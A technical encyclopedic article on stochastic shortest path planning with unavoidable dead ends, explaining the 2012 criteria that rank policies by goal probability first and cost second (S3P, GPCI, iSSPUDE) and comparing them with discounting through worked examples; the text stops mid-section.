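# Maximizing the chance of success first and minimizing cost second in stochastic shortest path planning

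## Reaching a goal when failure cannot be ruled out

Stochastic shortest path planning, studied in artificial intelligence and operations research, is the problem of reaching a goal at the least expected cost when actions have uncertain outcomes. A rover on Mars, a robot in a building with staircases and a commuter choosing between car and train all face versions of this problem. The standard theory assumes that at least one plan is certain to reach the goal. Many real tasks have no such plan, and the expected cost can then be infinite for every plan available. One alternative is to rank plans by their probability of reaching the goal, and to compare costs only between plans that are equally likely to succeed. Two papers formalized this ranking as a planning criterion in 2012, and researchers have revised and disputed it since.

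### The shortest path problem under chance

The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in state s. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. In a stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), some states are goals, a run stops accumulating cost once it enters one, and the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

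*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) uses the trip from home to work as an example, with minutes as the cost. Cycling takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but 71 in heavy traffic. The train gets the commuter to work in 37 minutes if it is on time, which happens with probability 9/10. If it is late, the commuter can go back home or wait, and each three-minute wait brings the train with probability 9/10.

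Suppose a commuter always waits for the train, and let J be the expected remaining time, in minutes, when the commuter is on the platform and the train is late. After three minutes, either the train comes, with a 35-minute ride ahead, or the commuter is back in the same position. So J = 3 + 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × J, which gives J = 38⅓. The whole trip takes 37⅓ minutes on average, so driving is still better.

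The same reasoning works in any SSP. If J(s) is the least expected cost from state s onward, then J is 0 at the goals and everywhere else satisfies the Bellman equation:

J(s) = min over actions a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · J(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The standard method of solution, value iteration, starts from a guess for J and applies the right-hand side to every state again and again until the numbers settle. The best policy then takes, in each state, the action that attains the minimum.

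This works under two assumptions, which Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) states in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*. First, there must be at least one proper policy, meaning a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1. Always waiting for the train is proper because the chance of still being on the platform shrinks tenfold with each wait and tends to zero, although no fixed number of waits is guaranteed to be enough. Second, every improper policy must have infinite expected cost, so any cycle that never leads to a goal must cost something. Otherwise idling could be optimal: if a loop is free and the last step to the goal costs 1, going round the loop forever costs less than reaching the goal. The second assumption is hard to check directly, so most exact solvers require every action outside the goal to have a positive cost, as Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011) note in *Heuristic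 Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*. When both assumptions hold, value iteration converges to the right answer from any starting guess.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) describes an airplane that may crash if it flies into a storm, and an attempt on Everest, where climbers risk death however well they plan.

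Dead ends do little harm if they are avoidable, meaning that some policy is certain to avoid them from the initial state. A robot that can take a corridor well away from the staircase has a proper policy with a finite cost, and that policy is better than any that risks a fall. Avoidable dead ends do complicate the computation, because value iteration over the whole state space never converges when the estimates for dead ends grow without limit. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld show that heuristic search methods, which update only the states reachable under the policy that currently looks best, still work, though some algorithms need small changes to make them stop. The estimates for dead ends rise until the policy that looks best no longer leads to them.

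The main difficulty arises when dead ends are unavoidable, meaning that every policy has some chance of entering one. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, give about the smallest possible example. From the initial state, action a leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and action b with probability 3/4. Otherwise, both lead to the same sink, which has no exit, so no policy is proper.

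If the first move and every step in the sink each cost 1, then counting only the first N steps in the sink, the expected cost is 1 + N/2 for action a and 1 + N/4 for action b. At N = 1,000 these costs are 501 and 251, so b correctly looks better. But a run that enters the sink never ends, and both expected costs go to infinity as N grows. Comparing total expected costs therefore gives a tie, as it would even between a policy that fails once in a million runs and one that always fails.

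Even a small chance of failure can make the expected cost infinite. In one of Teichteil-Königsbuch's examples, a policy that fails in 5% of runs has an expected cost of 1.1 if staying in the dead end costs nothing. If each step there costs 1 instead, the expected cost is infinite, although nothing on the way to the goal has changed.

### Planning for probability alone

One reaction is to forget about cost. The goal probability of a policy is the probability that it ever reaches a goal state from the initial state, and a Max-Prob policy is one whose goal probability is the highest attainable. The equation for the best goal probability P looks much like Bellman's:

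P(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · P(s′)

with P = 1 at the goals and P = 0 at dead ends. Randour and colleagues describe a linear program that solves it in polynomial time. In the example with the sink, P is 3/4 at the initial state and b is the right action.

For some tasks, the probability of success is all that matters. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor. The costs of inserting control rods or adjusting the coolant level are hard to estimate, and the penalty for a failed shutdown is even harder, but a planner that maximizes the probability of success needs none of these estimates. The idea was also familiar in theoretical work. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, from 1998, treats plan evaluation as deciding whether the plan's probability of reaching the goal exceeds a given threshold.

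Max-Prob planning ignores cost. Chang and Bansal compare an action that reaches the goal in one step with an action that leads there through a chain of k intermediate states. With a cost of 1 per step, the SSP costs are 1 and k + 1. Both routes reach the goal with probability 1, so a Max-Prob planner may return either one, however large k is.

Loops cause a second, more technical difficulty. If two states lead only to each other, their goal probability is 0. But if value iteration starts from the optimistic guess of 1 for both, each update copies the other state's 1 and the error never goes away. Starting from 0 avoids this but rules out heuristic search, which relies on optimistic guesses to skip most of the states. Kolobov and colleagues also work through a loop with an exit, where going round is free and leaving for the goal costs 1. With costs written as negative numbers, the right value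 is −1, but no update changes a starting guess of +1. Even with correct values, a policy that circles forever can look optimal at each step. Their algorithm, FRET, alternates ordinary updates with a search for such loops. It lowers the value of each loop to that of its best exit, or to the worst possible value if there is no exit.

### Probability first, then cost

The 2012 papers proposed combining goal probability and cost in a lexicographic order, which ranks policies the way a dictionary orders words. The policy with the higher goal probability ranks higher. If the probabilities are exactly equal, the policy with the lower cost ranks higher.

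Suppose policy A reaches the goal with probability 0.90 at a cost of 10, policy B with probability 0.90 at a cost of 7, and policy C with probability 0.91 at a cost of 500. The order, from best to worst, is C, B, A. If C's probability were 0.8999 instead, C would rank last.

The lexicographic order differs from assigning success a fixed value in units of cost. Someone who values reaching the goal at V units would accept C's extra 493 units of cost for an additional 0.01 probability of success only if V is above 49,300. Under the lexicographic order, C ranks first whatever V is, so the planner doesn't need to specify V. The rule also resolves the impasse in the sink example, since 3/4 is more than 1/2.

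It does not supply the second number, the cost. Comparing costs such as 10, 7 and 500 is meaningful only if they are finite, and the ordinary expected cost of a policy that sometimes fails may well be infinite. A criterion therefore has to specify which costs count when a run ends in a dead end, and the criteria published since 2012 differ mainly on this point.

### Practice before 2012

Planners most commonly dealt with this problem by discounting, which multiplies costs by a factor γ below 1 for every step into the future. A dead end that costs 1 per step forever then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 20 when γ is 0.95, so all expectations are finite again and value iteration converges. But this in effect sets the penalty for failure at 20, even though γ was chosen for a different reason. Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, wrote in 2018 that people often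 discount "purely for mathematical convenience".

The side effects were known early. In *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (2000) and a longer journal article, *The interaction of representations and planning objectives for decision-theoretic planning tasks* (2002), Koenig and Liu studied robots that operate near traps such as steep slopes and staircases. They assumed that for such a robot, reaching the goal often comes first and travel time second, which is an informal statement of the lexicographic criterion. They then asked which of the usual representations of a planning task respects this priority. These representations either penalize each action or reward reaching the goal, with or without discounting.

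If actions have costs and there is no discounting, the optimal plan is certain to reach the goal whenever such a plan exists. This follows from the divergence described above, because any plan that risks a trap has infinite expected cost and any proper plan is better. With discounting, neither representation has this property. Suppose the reward at the goal is 1 and γ is 0.95. A five-step route past the stairs with a 10% risk of falling is worth about 0.70 and a safe 20-step route only about 0.36, so the optimal plan takes the risky route. Koenig and Liu call this the trapping phenomenon. They explain it by showing that a discounting planner behaves like a gambler who is optimistic about uncertain outcomes, and they propose a remedy, selective state deletion, that works with standard planners.

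Their positive result, however, depends on some plan being certain to reach the goal. If none is, every plan has infinite expected cost when action costs are undiscounted, and the guarantee is empty.

A more explicit approach was to charge a fixed penalty, D, for reaching a dead end, though the user still had to choose its value. With D = 100 and no other charge in the sink, the two actions in Chang and Bansal's example cost 51 and 26, so b is correctly the better choice. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld point to the miniGPT package, which let the user specify D and capped every state's cost at D. They later worked out exactly what such a cap amounts to.

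In 2011 Kolobov and colleagues took a step toward strict priority with a class of problems called generalized SSPs. These allow zero-cost loops and even positive rewards, provided that the expected sum of the positive rewards stays finite. The planner must choose the best proper policy, even if some improper policy would cost less. They anticipated the objection that this puts the goal above total reward, and replied that a large enough reward for reaching the goal would lead to the same choice. They preferred to leave that reward out because its right size can be hard to determine. This approach only works if a proper policy exists. For problems without one, they used Max-Prob planning, which also fits inside their class but again leaves cost out of the objective.

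Meanwhile, the field was scoring planners on both success and cost. The International Planning Competition introduced a probabilistic track in 2004, which Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005) describe in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*. According to *Engineering a Conformant Probabilistic Planner*, an account of one of the entries, each planner had five minutes for each of 24 problems, and on the goal-based problems a simulation succeeded if it ended in a goal state. One of the domains, Exploding Blocksworld, became a standard test for dead ends. It is a stacking task in which putting a block down can permanently destroy the block or table underneath.

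The organizers ranked the entrants in several ways, including a goal-based ranking that ignored action costs. The overall ranking gave 500 points for reaching the goal and subtracted action costs, so one percentage point of success was worth 5 units of cost. In *mGPT* (2005), Bonet and Geffner list their planner's failed and successful runs next to its reward. On one problem with five blocks, it succeeded in all 30 runs and earned an average of 494.1 points, so its actions cost about 6 points per run. The 2008 competition gave more weight to success. On its 15 Exploding Blocks World problems, each planner ran its policy 100 times per problem, and the planner with the largest share of successful runs won. Kolobov and colleagues observe that this was in effect a contest in Max-Prob planning. With 2 GB of memory, the exact methods FRET and value iteration solved only the first six and the first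 four problems, respectively.

*Action Schema Networks* (2017), which trains neural networks to produce policies, still reports the same two numbers as these earlier competitions, giving the number of successful trials with the mean cost of reaching the goal in brackets. On one problem about driving with unreliable tires, the network and a rival planner both succeeded in all 30 trials, at mean costs of 34.87 and 35.70. A reader of that table compares the successes first, then the costs if the successes are tied.

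According to Teichteil-Königsbuch, no method as of 2012 optimized the probability of reaching the goal and the expected cost together. Planners could maximize the probability, minimize expected cost when success was certain, or discount future costs, which might produce a policy that did reasonably well on both.

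## The 2012 safest-then-shortest criterion, which averages cost over successful runs

In 2012, Teichteil-Königsbuch published a method that optimizes both goal probability and cost. The aim in a stochastic safest and shortest path problem (S3P) is to find, among all Max-Prob policies, one with the lowest average cost over the runs that reach the goal. Failed runs lower a policy's goal probability but don't affect its cost. That same year, Kolobov and colleagues also put goal probability before cost in problems with an infinite penalty for failure, which they called iSSPUDE problems.

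When the two assumptions of the standard theory hold, every run of a Max-Prob policy succeeds. The average cost over successful runs is then the ordinary expected cost, so the new criterion has the same optimal policies as the standard one.

### Goal probability and goal-cost

A policy π has, for each state s, a goal probability P(s) and a goal-cost K(s), which is the average total cost of the runs from s that reach the goal.

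To compute them, Teichteil-Königsbuch starts with a limit on the number of steps. Let Pₙ(s) be the probability of reaching the goal within n steps, and Kₙ(s) the average cost of the runs that do so. With no steps left, P₀ is 1 at the goals and 0 everywhere else, and K₀ is 0. Each further step then follows from the one before:

Pₙ(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · Pₙ₋₁(s′)

Kₙ(s) = C(s, π(s)) + Σ [ T(s, π(s), s′) · Pₙ₋₁(s′) / Pₙ(s) ] · Kₙ₋₁(s′)

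The sums run over the possible next states s′, and the second equation applies only where Pₙ(s) is positive. (In the original, the cost of an action may also depend on the state it leads to.)

The second equation looks like the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, except that it weights each next state by its share of the successful runs. Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with probability 1/2 each, and the policy then succeeds in 80% of runs from x and 20% of runs from y. Out of 100 runs, 40 succeed through x and 10 succeed through y, so x gets a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the remaining cost is 3 from x and 13 from y, the average remaining cost is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 13 = 5, where the ordinary weights would give 8.

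The bracket in the equation makes this correction. Kolobov and colleagues, who use the same ratio, explain it as the probability that the action led to s′, given that the run reached the goal. The weights add up to 1. A dead end has weight 0 because no successful run passes through one, so the cost of staying there doesn't enter the calculation.

### Why the goal-cost is always finite

Ordinary expected cost can diverge as n grows, but P and K converge to finite values for every stationary policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. This requires only that there are finitely many states and actions, and that a goal, once reached, is never left and adds no further cost.

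This holds for the probability because Pₙ(s) can only rise with n and cannot exceed 1. For the cost, the argument concerns the states from which the policy has some chance of reaching the goal. From each of them, it reaches the goal within some fixed number of steps N with at least some probability δ above 0. The chance that a run is still among these states is therefore at most 1 − δ after N steps, at most (1 − δ)² after 2N steps, and so on. Very long successful runs are so rare that their costs add up to a finite amount. Teichteil-Königsbuch proves this by showing that the matrix of transitions among these states is a contraction, which means that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any vector toward zero. The standard theory needs the same property over the whole state space, where it does not hold when there are dead ends.

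Suppose each attempt from a state has cost 1 and leads to the goal with probability 0.3, to a dead end with probability 0.2 and back to the same state with probability 0.5. The goal probability P satisfies P = 0.3 + 0.5 × P, so it is 0.6. The weight on returning to the same state is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.5, so K = 1 + 0.5 × K, which gives K = 2. A successful run therefore takes two attempts on average, but if the dead end has cost 1 per step, the ordinary expected cost of the same policy is infinite.

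There are finitely many stationary policies, each with a finite goal-cost, so at least one is optimal, even if some costs are negative. The S3P class therefore contains both the ordinary SSPs and the generalized SSPs of 2011, which allowed either objective but did not combine them.

The restriction to stationary policies matters here, though, because without it there may be no best policy. Imagine a loop that gives a reward of 1 on each lap and has an exit to the goal. A stationary policy either leaves at once or goes round forever, and only the first reaches the goal. A policy that could count its laps could always do better by adding another lap before leaving.

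### Four policies in one small problem

Teichteil-Königsbuch illustrates the criterion with an initial state I, a goal G, a dead end d and an intermediate state s. There are four actions in I:

- a1 costs 1 and leads to G with probability 0.9 and to s with probability 0.1.
- a2 has the same outcomes but costs 2.
- a3 has a cost of −1, so it pays the planner, and leads to s with probability 0.1 and to d with probability 0.9.
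- aI leaves the planner in I.

The only action in s has cost 1 and leads to G or d with probability 1/2 each. Staying in d has cost 0. State I is the only state with a choice, so each of its four actions defines one policy.

With a1 or a2, the goal probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. With a3 it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and with aI it is 0.

The ordinary expected cost from s onward is 1, so the total is 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 for a1, 2.1 for a2 and −1 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.9 for a3. Waiting in I forever has infinite cost. A planner that minimizes expected cost therefore takes a3 and fails in 95% of runs.

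Only two paths count toward the goal-cost of a1. The direct one has probability 0.9 and cost 1, and the one through s has probability 0.05 and cost 2. The average is (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.95 = 1/0.95, or about 1.05. For a2 it is (0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 3) / 0.95 = 1.95/0.95, or about 2.05. The paper gives 1.85, which is an arithmetic error. Since a1 and a2 have the same probability of success and a1 has the lower goal-cost, a1 is the S3P policy.

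| Action in I | Goal probability | Ordinary expected cost | Goal-cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| a2 | 0.95 | 2.1 | 2.05 |
| a3 | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0 |
| aI | 0 | infinite | undefined |

A charge for each step in d, which makes every ordinary expected cost infinite, leaves the goal probabilities and goal-costs exactly as they are.

The problem remains even if a3 has a positive cost, though the effect is smaller. If a3 cost 0.5, its expected cost would be 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6, still well below 1.1. When dead ends add no cost, a policy can lower its expected cost by failing quickly.

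The goal-cost of a3 is 0, the lowest in the table, because its only successful path costs −1 and then 1. A planner that minimized goal-cost alone would therefore also pick the policy that nearly always fails. More generally, a policy can lower its goal-cost by failing on runs that would otherwise reach the goal at high cost. If a policy that takes a1 could enter the dead end from s, its goal-cost would drop from 1.05 to 1, since only the direct path would still succeed. Its goal probability would also drop, from 0.95 to 0.9, so it would rank lower in the lexicographic order. Comparing goal-costs is fair only between policies that are equally likely to succeed.

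### Computing the best policy

To find an optimal policy without evaluating every one, Teichteil-Königsbuch gives an algorithm called GPCI (Goal-Probability and -Cost Iteration), which works in two stages.

The first stage, Max-Prob planning, uses value iteration to find P\*(s), the highest probability of reaching a goal from each state s. The values start at 1 for goal states and 0 for all others.

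The second stage minimizes the goal-cost, but only over actions that preserve the best probability, meaning those for which Σ T(s, a, s′) · P\*(s′) equals P\*(s). States with P\*(s) = 0 keep a cost of 0. For the others, the update is:

K\*ₙ(s) = min over preserving actions a of { C(s, a) + Σ [ T(s, a, s′) · P\*(s′) / P\*(s) ] · K\*ₙ₋₁(s′) }

When these values settle, the policy takes an action that attains the minimum in each state.

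In the four-policy example, the first sweep gives P\*(s) = 0.5 and P\*(I) = 0.9, since s still had the value 0 when the update for I used it. The second sweep raises P\*(I) to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and nothing changes after that. Actions a1 and a2 both preserve 0.95, while a3 gives only 0.05 and is eliminated. Action aI also remains, because it leads back to I with certainty and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

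Suppose aI costs 1. In the first sweep of the second stage, a1 and aI both have a value of 1, and a2 has a value of 2. In the second sweep, the value of s is 1, so the value of a1 is 1 + (0.05/0.95) × 1, or about 1.05, and the value of aI is 1 + 1 = 2. From then on, a1 has the lowest value, and the value of I stays at 1.05.

The number of operations needed to reach a given precision grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, as it does for the Bellman equation. The speed of convergence depends on the contraction described above, so problems with long, slow loops on the way to the goal take more sweeps.

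The test for preserving actions requires exact equality, but iteration usually approaches P\* without reaching it. Suppose action a reaches the goal with certainty at a cost of 10. Action b costs 1 and leads to a state t, where each attempt costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 1/2. Both actions succeed with probability 1, and b has the lower expected cost, 3. But after 20 sweeps the estimate for t is still about one millionth short of 1, so an exact comparison would reject b. With a tolerance for small differences, the planner would keep b, but it would also keep any action that really is slightly less safe.

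*An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) uses a similar procedure, but its second criterion is an exponential function of cost. The algorithm updates probabilities and costs in the same sweep, and stops only when the changes are small and every excluded action is strictly worse than the best one under the current estimates. This test catches an excluded action that now ties with the best, but not one like b, whose estimate is still rising when the sweeps end.

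### The action that waits forever

GPCI comes with a guarantee only if every action outside the goal has a strictly positive cost. The reason is aI.

Waiting one step in I with aI and then taking a1 is as safe as taking a1 immediately, so the first stage correctly counts aI as preserving the best probability. But a stationary policy that chooses aI in I chooses it every time, so its probability of reaching the goal is 0, even though each step looks optimal on its own.

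If waiting costs nothing, the second stage makes things worse. Its first sweep gives aI a value of 0 and a1 a value of 1. In the next sweep, the values are 0 + 0 = 0 for aI and 1.05 for a1. The value of I therefore stays at 0, and the planner returns a policy that never moves. If waiting had a negative cost, the value of I would fall without limit.

Any positive cost for waiting prevents this, though a smaller cost takes more sweeps. If waiting costs 0.01, the value of I starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 per sweep. At the 106th sweep, waiting would come to 1.06, which is more than 1.05, so the calculation selects a1 from then on.

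The same reasoning covers larger problems. An action that preserves the best probability keeps P\* the same on average from one step to the next. A policy of such actions therefore achieves P\* as long as its runs eventually end, either at a goal, where P\* is 1, or at a dead end, where it is 0. It can fall short only by circling forever among states where P\* is above 0. If costs are positive, circling forever has an infinite total cost in the second stage, so minimizing cost rules out these policies. Teichteil-Königsbuch describes this intuition but omits the proof of the theorem because it was too long for the paper.

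An optimal stationary policy exists for any costs, including negative ones, but GPCI finds it reliably only when all costs are positive. The four-policy example doesn't meet this condition, since a3 has a cost of −1. This doesn't affect the result, because the first stage eliminates a3.

### Tests on six domains

Teichteil-Königsbuch compared GPCI with three other planners. Value iteration and LRTDP, a heuristic search method that updates the states it visits on simulated runs, both minimize expected cost, with or without discounting. RFF, an older planner, aims for a high goal probability and a low goal-cost but guarantees neither. The evaluation equations above gave the goal probability and goal-cost of the value iteration and LRTDP policies without sampling error. The paper shows one problem from each domain because the planners' relative performance was the same on every problem that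 all of them could solve.

Two domains from the planning competitions, Blocksworld and Rectangle Tireworld, have proper policies. As the theory predicts, GPCI, value iteration and LRTDP, all run without discounting, found policies with a goal probability of 1 and the same goal-cost. RFF was fast, but its goal-cost was far from the minimum.

Two other competition domains, Exploding Blocksworld and Triangle Tireworld, have no proper policy, and the best goal probability in each is very slightly below 1. Value iteration and LRTDP never converged on these without discounting. With discounting, they found the same policies as GPCI if the discount factor γ was above 0.95 for Triangle Tireworld and above 0.3 for Exploding Blocksworld. RFF did not reach the best goal probability in either domain.

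On the standard benchmarks, then, discounting did give the S3P policy. The paper attributes this to the dead ends, which all cost the same in these domains, α/(1 − γ) for some constant α. With γ high enough, this uniform penalty for failure is large enough to put safety first, and it does not affect the choice between equally safe policies. However, the necessary γ differs between domains and cannot be known in advance.

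### Two grid worlds where discounting fails

The competition domains were too simple to distinguish the criteria, so Teichteil-Königsbuch designed two problems in which failures have different costs. An agent must cross a grid to reach a goal. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stay put, at a cost of 1. It can go through doors D1 and D2 or through doors D3 and D4, and the second route is more direct.

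In the first version, grid-I, doors close with probability 0.25 and never reopen. The cost of every later step rises from 1 to 2 after D1 or D2 closes, and from 1 to 4 after D3 or D4 closes. The route through D3 and D4 is less risky, so it is the S3P choice, but an agent that fails there incurs twice the cost per step.

Suppose, for illustration, that the route through D3 and D4 fails in 40% of runs and the other route fails in 60%. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 per step forever adds up to 100. The expected costs of failure are roughly 0.4 × 400 = 160 and 0.6 × 200 = 120, so the planner takes the riskier route. Raising γ to 0.999 changes these to 1,600 and 1,200. A higher γ raises the cost of failure on both routes in the same proportion, so their order never changes.

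In the experiment, value iteration and LRTDP used discount factors above 0.99 but still had a lower goal probability than GPCI. Even RFF, which has no guarantees, did better than both. The goal-costs of value iteration and LRTDP cannot be compared with GPCI's because they are averages over a different and smaller set of successful runs.

In grid-II, the doors stay open, but each time the agent goes through one, the goal disappears with probability 0.25. The extra costs apply as before. Both routes have two doors, so each succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, and they differ only in cost. Successful runs are cheaper through D3 and D4. Value iteration, LRTDP and RFF all reached the best goal probability, but with a much higher goal-cost than GPCI.

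The other planners were in effect choosing a route for its lower cost after failure. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the other 20, and γ is again 0.99. The longer route adds 10 steps to the 56% of runs that succeed, or about 6 on average over all runs. In the 44% that fail, it saves 2 per step for the equivalent of about 100 steps, or about 88 on average over all runs. The discounting planner therefore chooses the longer route.

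Whether that is a mistake depends on what the extra costs represent. If they are an artifact of the model, such as fuel that a stranded robot would not burn, they should not influence the route. If they would actually be incurred, ignoring them is harder to defend. S3P ignores all the costs of a failed run, including those from before the failure. A 2017 paper that Teichteil-Königsbuch co-wrote, *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, changed this.

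GPCI was also the fastest of the four on the grids, although it uses no heuristic search. According to the paper, this is because GPCI, unlike the others, does not spend time optimizing what happens after the goal is out of reach.

### How far the case against discounting goes

Teichteil-Königsbuch, Vidal and Infantes (2011) argued in *Extending Classical Planning Heuristics to Probabilistic Planning with Dead-Ends* that problems with potential dead ends require discounting. They adapted two classical planning heuristics to discounted costs and solved more problems with them than with the undiscounted versions. In the 2012 paper, Teichteil-Königsbuch reversed this position, objecting that discounting can produce a policy that is less safe than it could be, as in grid-I, or one that is as safe as possible but has a higher average cost than necessary when it succeeds, as in grid-II.

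Discounting can also fail when nothing is uncertain. If idling costs 1 per step and γ is 0.9, idling forever has a discounted cost of 10, so a planner would never choose an action that reaches the goal in one step at a cost of 11. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) analyze when discounting makes a planner miss its goal in such deterministic problems. They recommend optimizing the true cost, such as time or energy, and ending the run at the goal, which makes a discount factor unnecessary.

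The objection is much weaker if every step costs the same, before and after failure. With a cost of 1 per step, a run that reaches the goal after τ steps has a discounted cost of (1 − γ^τ)/(1 − γ), and a failed run has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ) no matter when it fails. Minimizing the expected discounted cost is then the same as maximizing the average of γ^τ, with failed runs counted as 0, which is the expected discounted reward when reaching the goal earns 1.

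Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, study a reward of this form in problems with a fixed maximum number of steps. Let p be a policy's probability of success, L the average number of steps in its successful runs, and ε = 1 − γ. For small ε, they show that the expected discounted reward is

p · (1 − ε · (L − 1)) + an error of order ε²

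As γ approaches 1, ε vanishes, so policies are ranked first by higher p and then, among those with the same p, by smaller L. When there are finitely many policies, every γ above some threshold therefore gives exactly the S3P ordering, with steps as the cost. Ayoub and colleagues used this result to train language models to solve mathematics problems with less written reasoning. Discounting the reward for a correct answer made responses substantially shorter, and accuracy matched that of training without discounting.

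The closer a risky policy's probability of success is to the safest policy's, the higher γ must be for the safest policy to be preferred. In one of the paper's examples, a safe policy always succeeds, in three or four steps, and a risky one succeeds in two steps with probability p. If the safe policy takes three steps half the time, γ must be above about 0.93 when p is 0.9, and above about 0.993 when p is 0.99. S3P needs no such threshold and allows any positive costs, not just a count of steps.

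## The 2012 formulation with an infinite penalty for failure

In 2012, Kolobov and colleagues arrived at nearly the same criterion as S3P by considering the penalty for failure. They define three classes of problem. In an SSPADE (an SSP with avoidable dead ends), some policy is certain to reach the goal from the initial state. The other two classes allow unavoidable dead ends and impose a penalty D for entering one. D is finite in an fSSPUDE and infinite in an iSSPUDE. The lexicographic order applies only to iSSPUDEs.

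### When each class fits

An SSPADE relaxes the standard theory slightly. It needs a policy that reaches the goal with certainty from a known initial state, rather than from every state as in an ordinary SSP. The best policy is still the one with the lowest expected cost, and heuristic search can find it. Limiting value iteration to the states reachable from the initial state would not be enough, because these can include dead ends, where the cost estimates grow without limit.

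*Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Kolobov's doctoral thesis (2013), describes the changes that common search algorithms require to handle dead ends. In RTDP and its successor LRTDP, a simulated run that enters a dead end never finishes. Capping the length of each run solves this, but the planner is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the cap is at least the number of states, which may make runs wastefully long. LAO\* evaluates each candidate policy with a procedure that never halts on dead ends, so it requires a limit on iterations, while its variant ILAO\* works unchanged.

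Kolobov and colleagues illustrate the finite penalty with someone who bought an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A business jet is expensive but almost certain to arrive on time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the traveler could miss a connection and therefore the concert. Suppose the jet costs 20,000 and fails 1% of the time, the airline costs 200 and fails 30% of the time, and missing the concert costs 500. The expected costs are 20,005 for the jet and 350 for the airline, so a rational traveler takes the airline. Under the lexicographic order, the traveler would take the jet because it is more likely to arrive on time.

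The 2012 paper illustrates the infinite penalty with the ascent of Everest, assuming that people regard their own lives as priceless. Every plan then has an infinite expected cost, so the paper proposes the lexicographic order. It treats maximizing the chance of reaching the summit as equivalent to minimizing the risk of a fatal accident, which is true only if every climb ends at the summit or in death. If the climbers can turn back, continuing in bad weather may give them both the best chance of reaching the summit and the highest risk of dying.

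### The finite penalty and the option of giving up

The simplest rule would be to add a penalty of D when the planner enters a dead end, and stop there. But a task description marks the goals and not the dead ends, so the planner has to discover them as it goes. The rule can also make a state with some chance of success cost more than a dead end.

Kolobov and colleagues show this with a state s that has a single action. The action costs ε(D + 1) and leads to the goal with probability ε and to a dead end with probability 1 − ε. The expected cost of s is

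ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε) · D = D + ε

With D = 100 and ε = 0.01, the action costs 1.01 and state s costs 100.01, while a dead end costs 100. The paper adds that raising D doesn't help, because s always costs ε more than a dead end. But this is because the action's cost in the example rises with D. If it stayed at 1.01, s would cost less than a dead end for any D above 101. Still, for every D, some problem has a state like s that costs more than a dead end.

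They therefore changed the rule. Whenever the expected cost of going on is D or more, the planner pays D and gives up. The Bellman equation becomes

J(s) = min { D, min over actions a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · J(s′) ] }

This is the same as giving every state an extra action that costs D and leads to a goal with certainty. The problem then has a proper policy and is an ordinary SSP, so the standard algorithms solve it. The cap in the miniGPT package has exactly this effect. The planner also doesn't need a list of dead ends, because their estimates rise to D and stay there. Conversely, any ordinary SSP is an fSSPUDE if D equals the highest optimal cost of any state, since giving up is then never better than going on. The two classes are therefore equivalent.

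The planner may also give up in states that are not dead ends. Suppose a policy reaches the goal from some state with probability P, and its average cost before it succeeds or fails is c. Continuing has an expected cost of c + (1 − P) · D, which is less than the penalty D for giving up only if c is less than P · D. D is therefore, in effect, the value of reaching the goal. If the airline in the concert example charged 400, the trip would have an expected cost of 400 + 0.3 × 500 = 550, so the traveler would do better to stay home and lose 500. Kolobov and colleagues set the penalty at the price of the concert ticket in one place and describe it as the pleasure forgone in another. The pleasure is the better measure, since the traveler has already paid for the ticket whether or not they go.

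One formula in the paper misleadingly defines a policy's cost as the smaller of D and its ordinary expected cost. Any policy that may end in a costly dead end has an infinite expected cost, so all such policies would cost exactly D. The algorithms and worked examples instead apply the cap of D in every state, which gives different policies different costs.

### Turning the infinite-penalty problem into an ordinary one

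Like S3P, an iSSPUDE ranks policies by goal probability and then by the expected cost of the runs that reach the goal. Unlike S3P, it keeps the second assumption of the standard theory, which excludes free loops. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld point out this restriction in *Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs with Dead Ends*, a workshop version of the paper.

The formula for the second number does not quite match this description. It adds up the costs in all states from which the policy can still reach the goal, including the costs of runs that pass through those states but later fail. For action a1 in Teichteil-Königsbuch's four-policy example, the formula gives 1.1, while the average over successful runs, which is what the algorithms compute, is 1.05.

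Teichteil-Königsbuch built up the goal-cost from a limit on the number of steps. Kolobov and colleagues instead construct a new problem whose ordinary solution is the answer. As in GPCI, an action a preserves the best goal probability P\*(s) if

P\*(s) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · P\*(s′)

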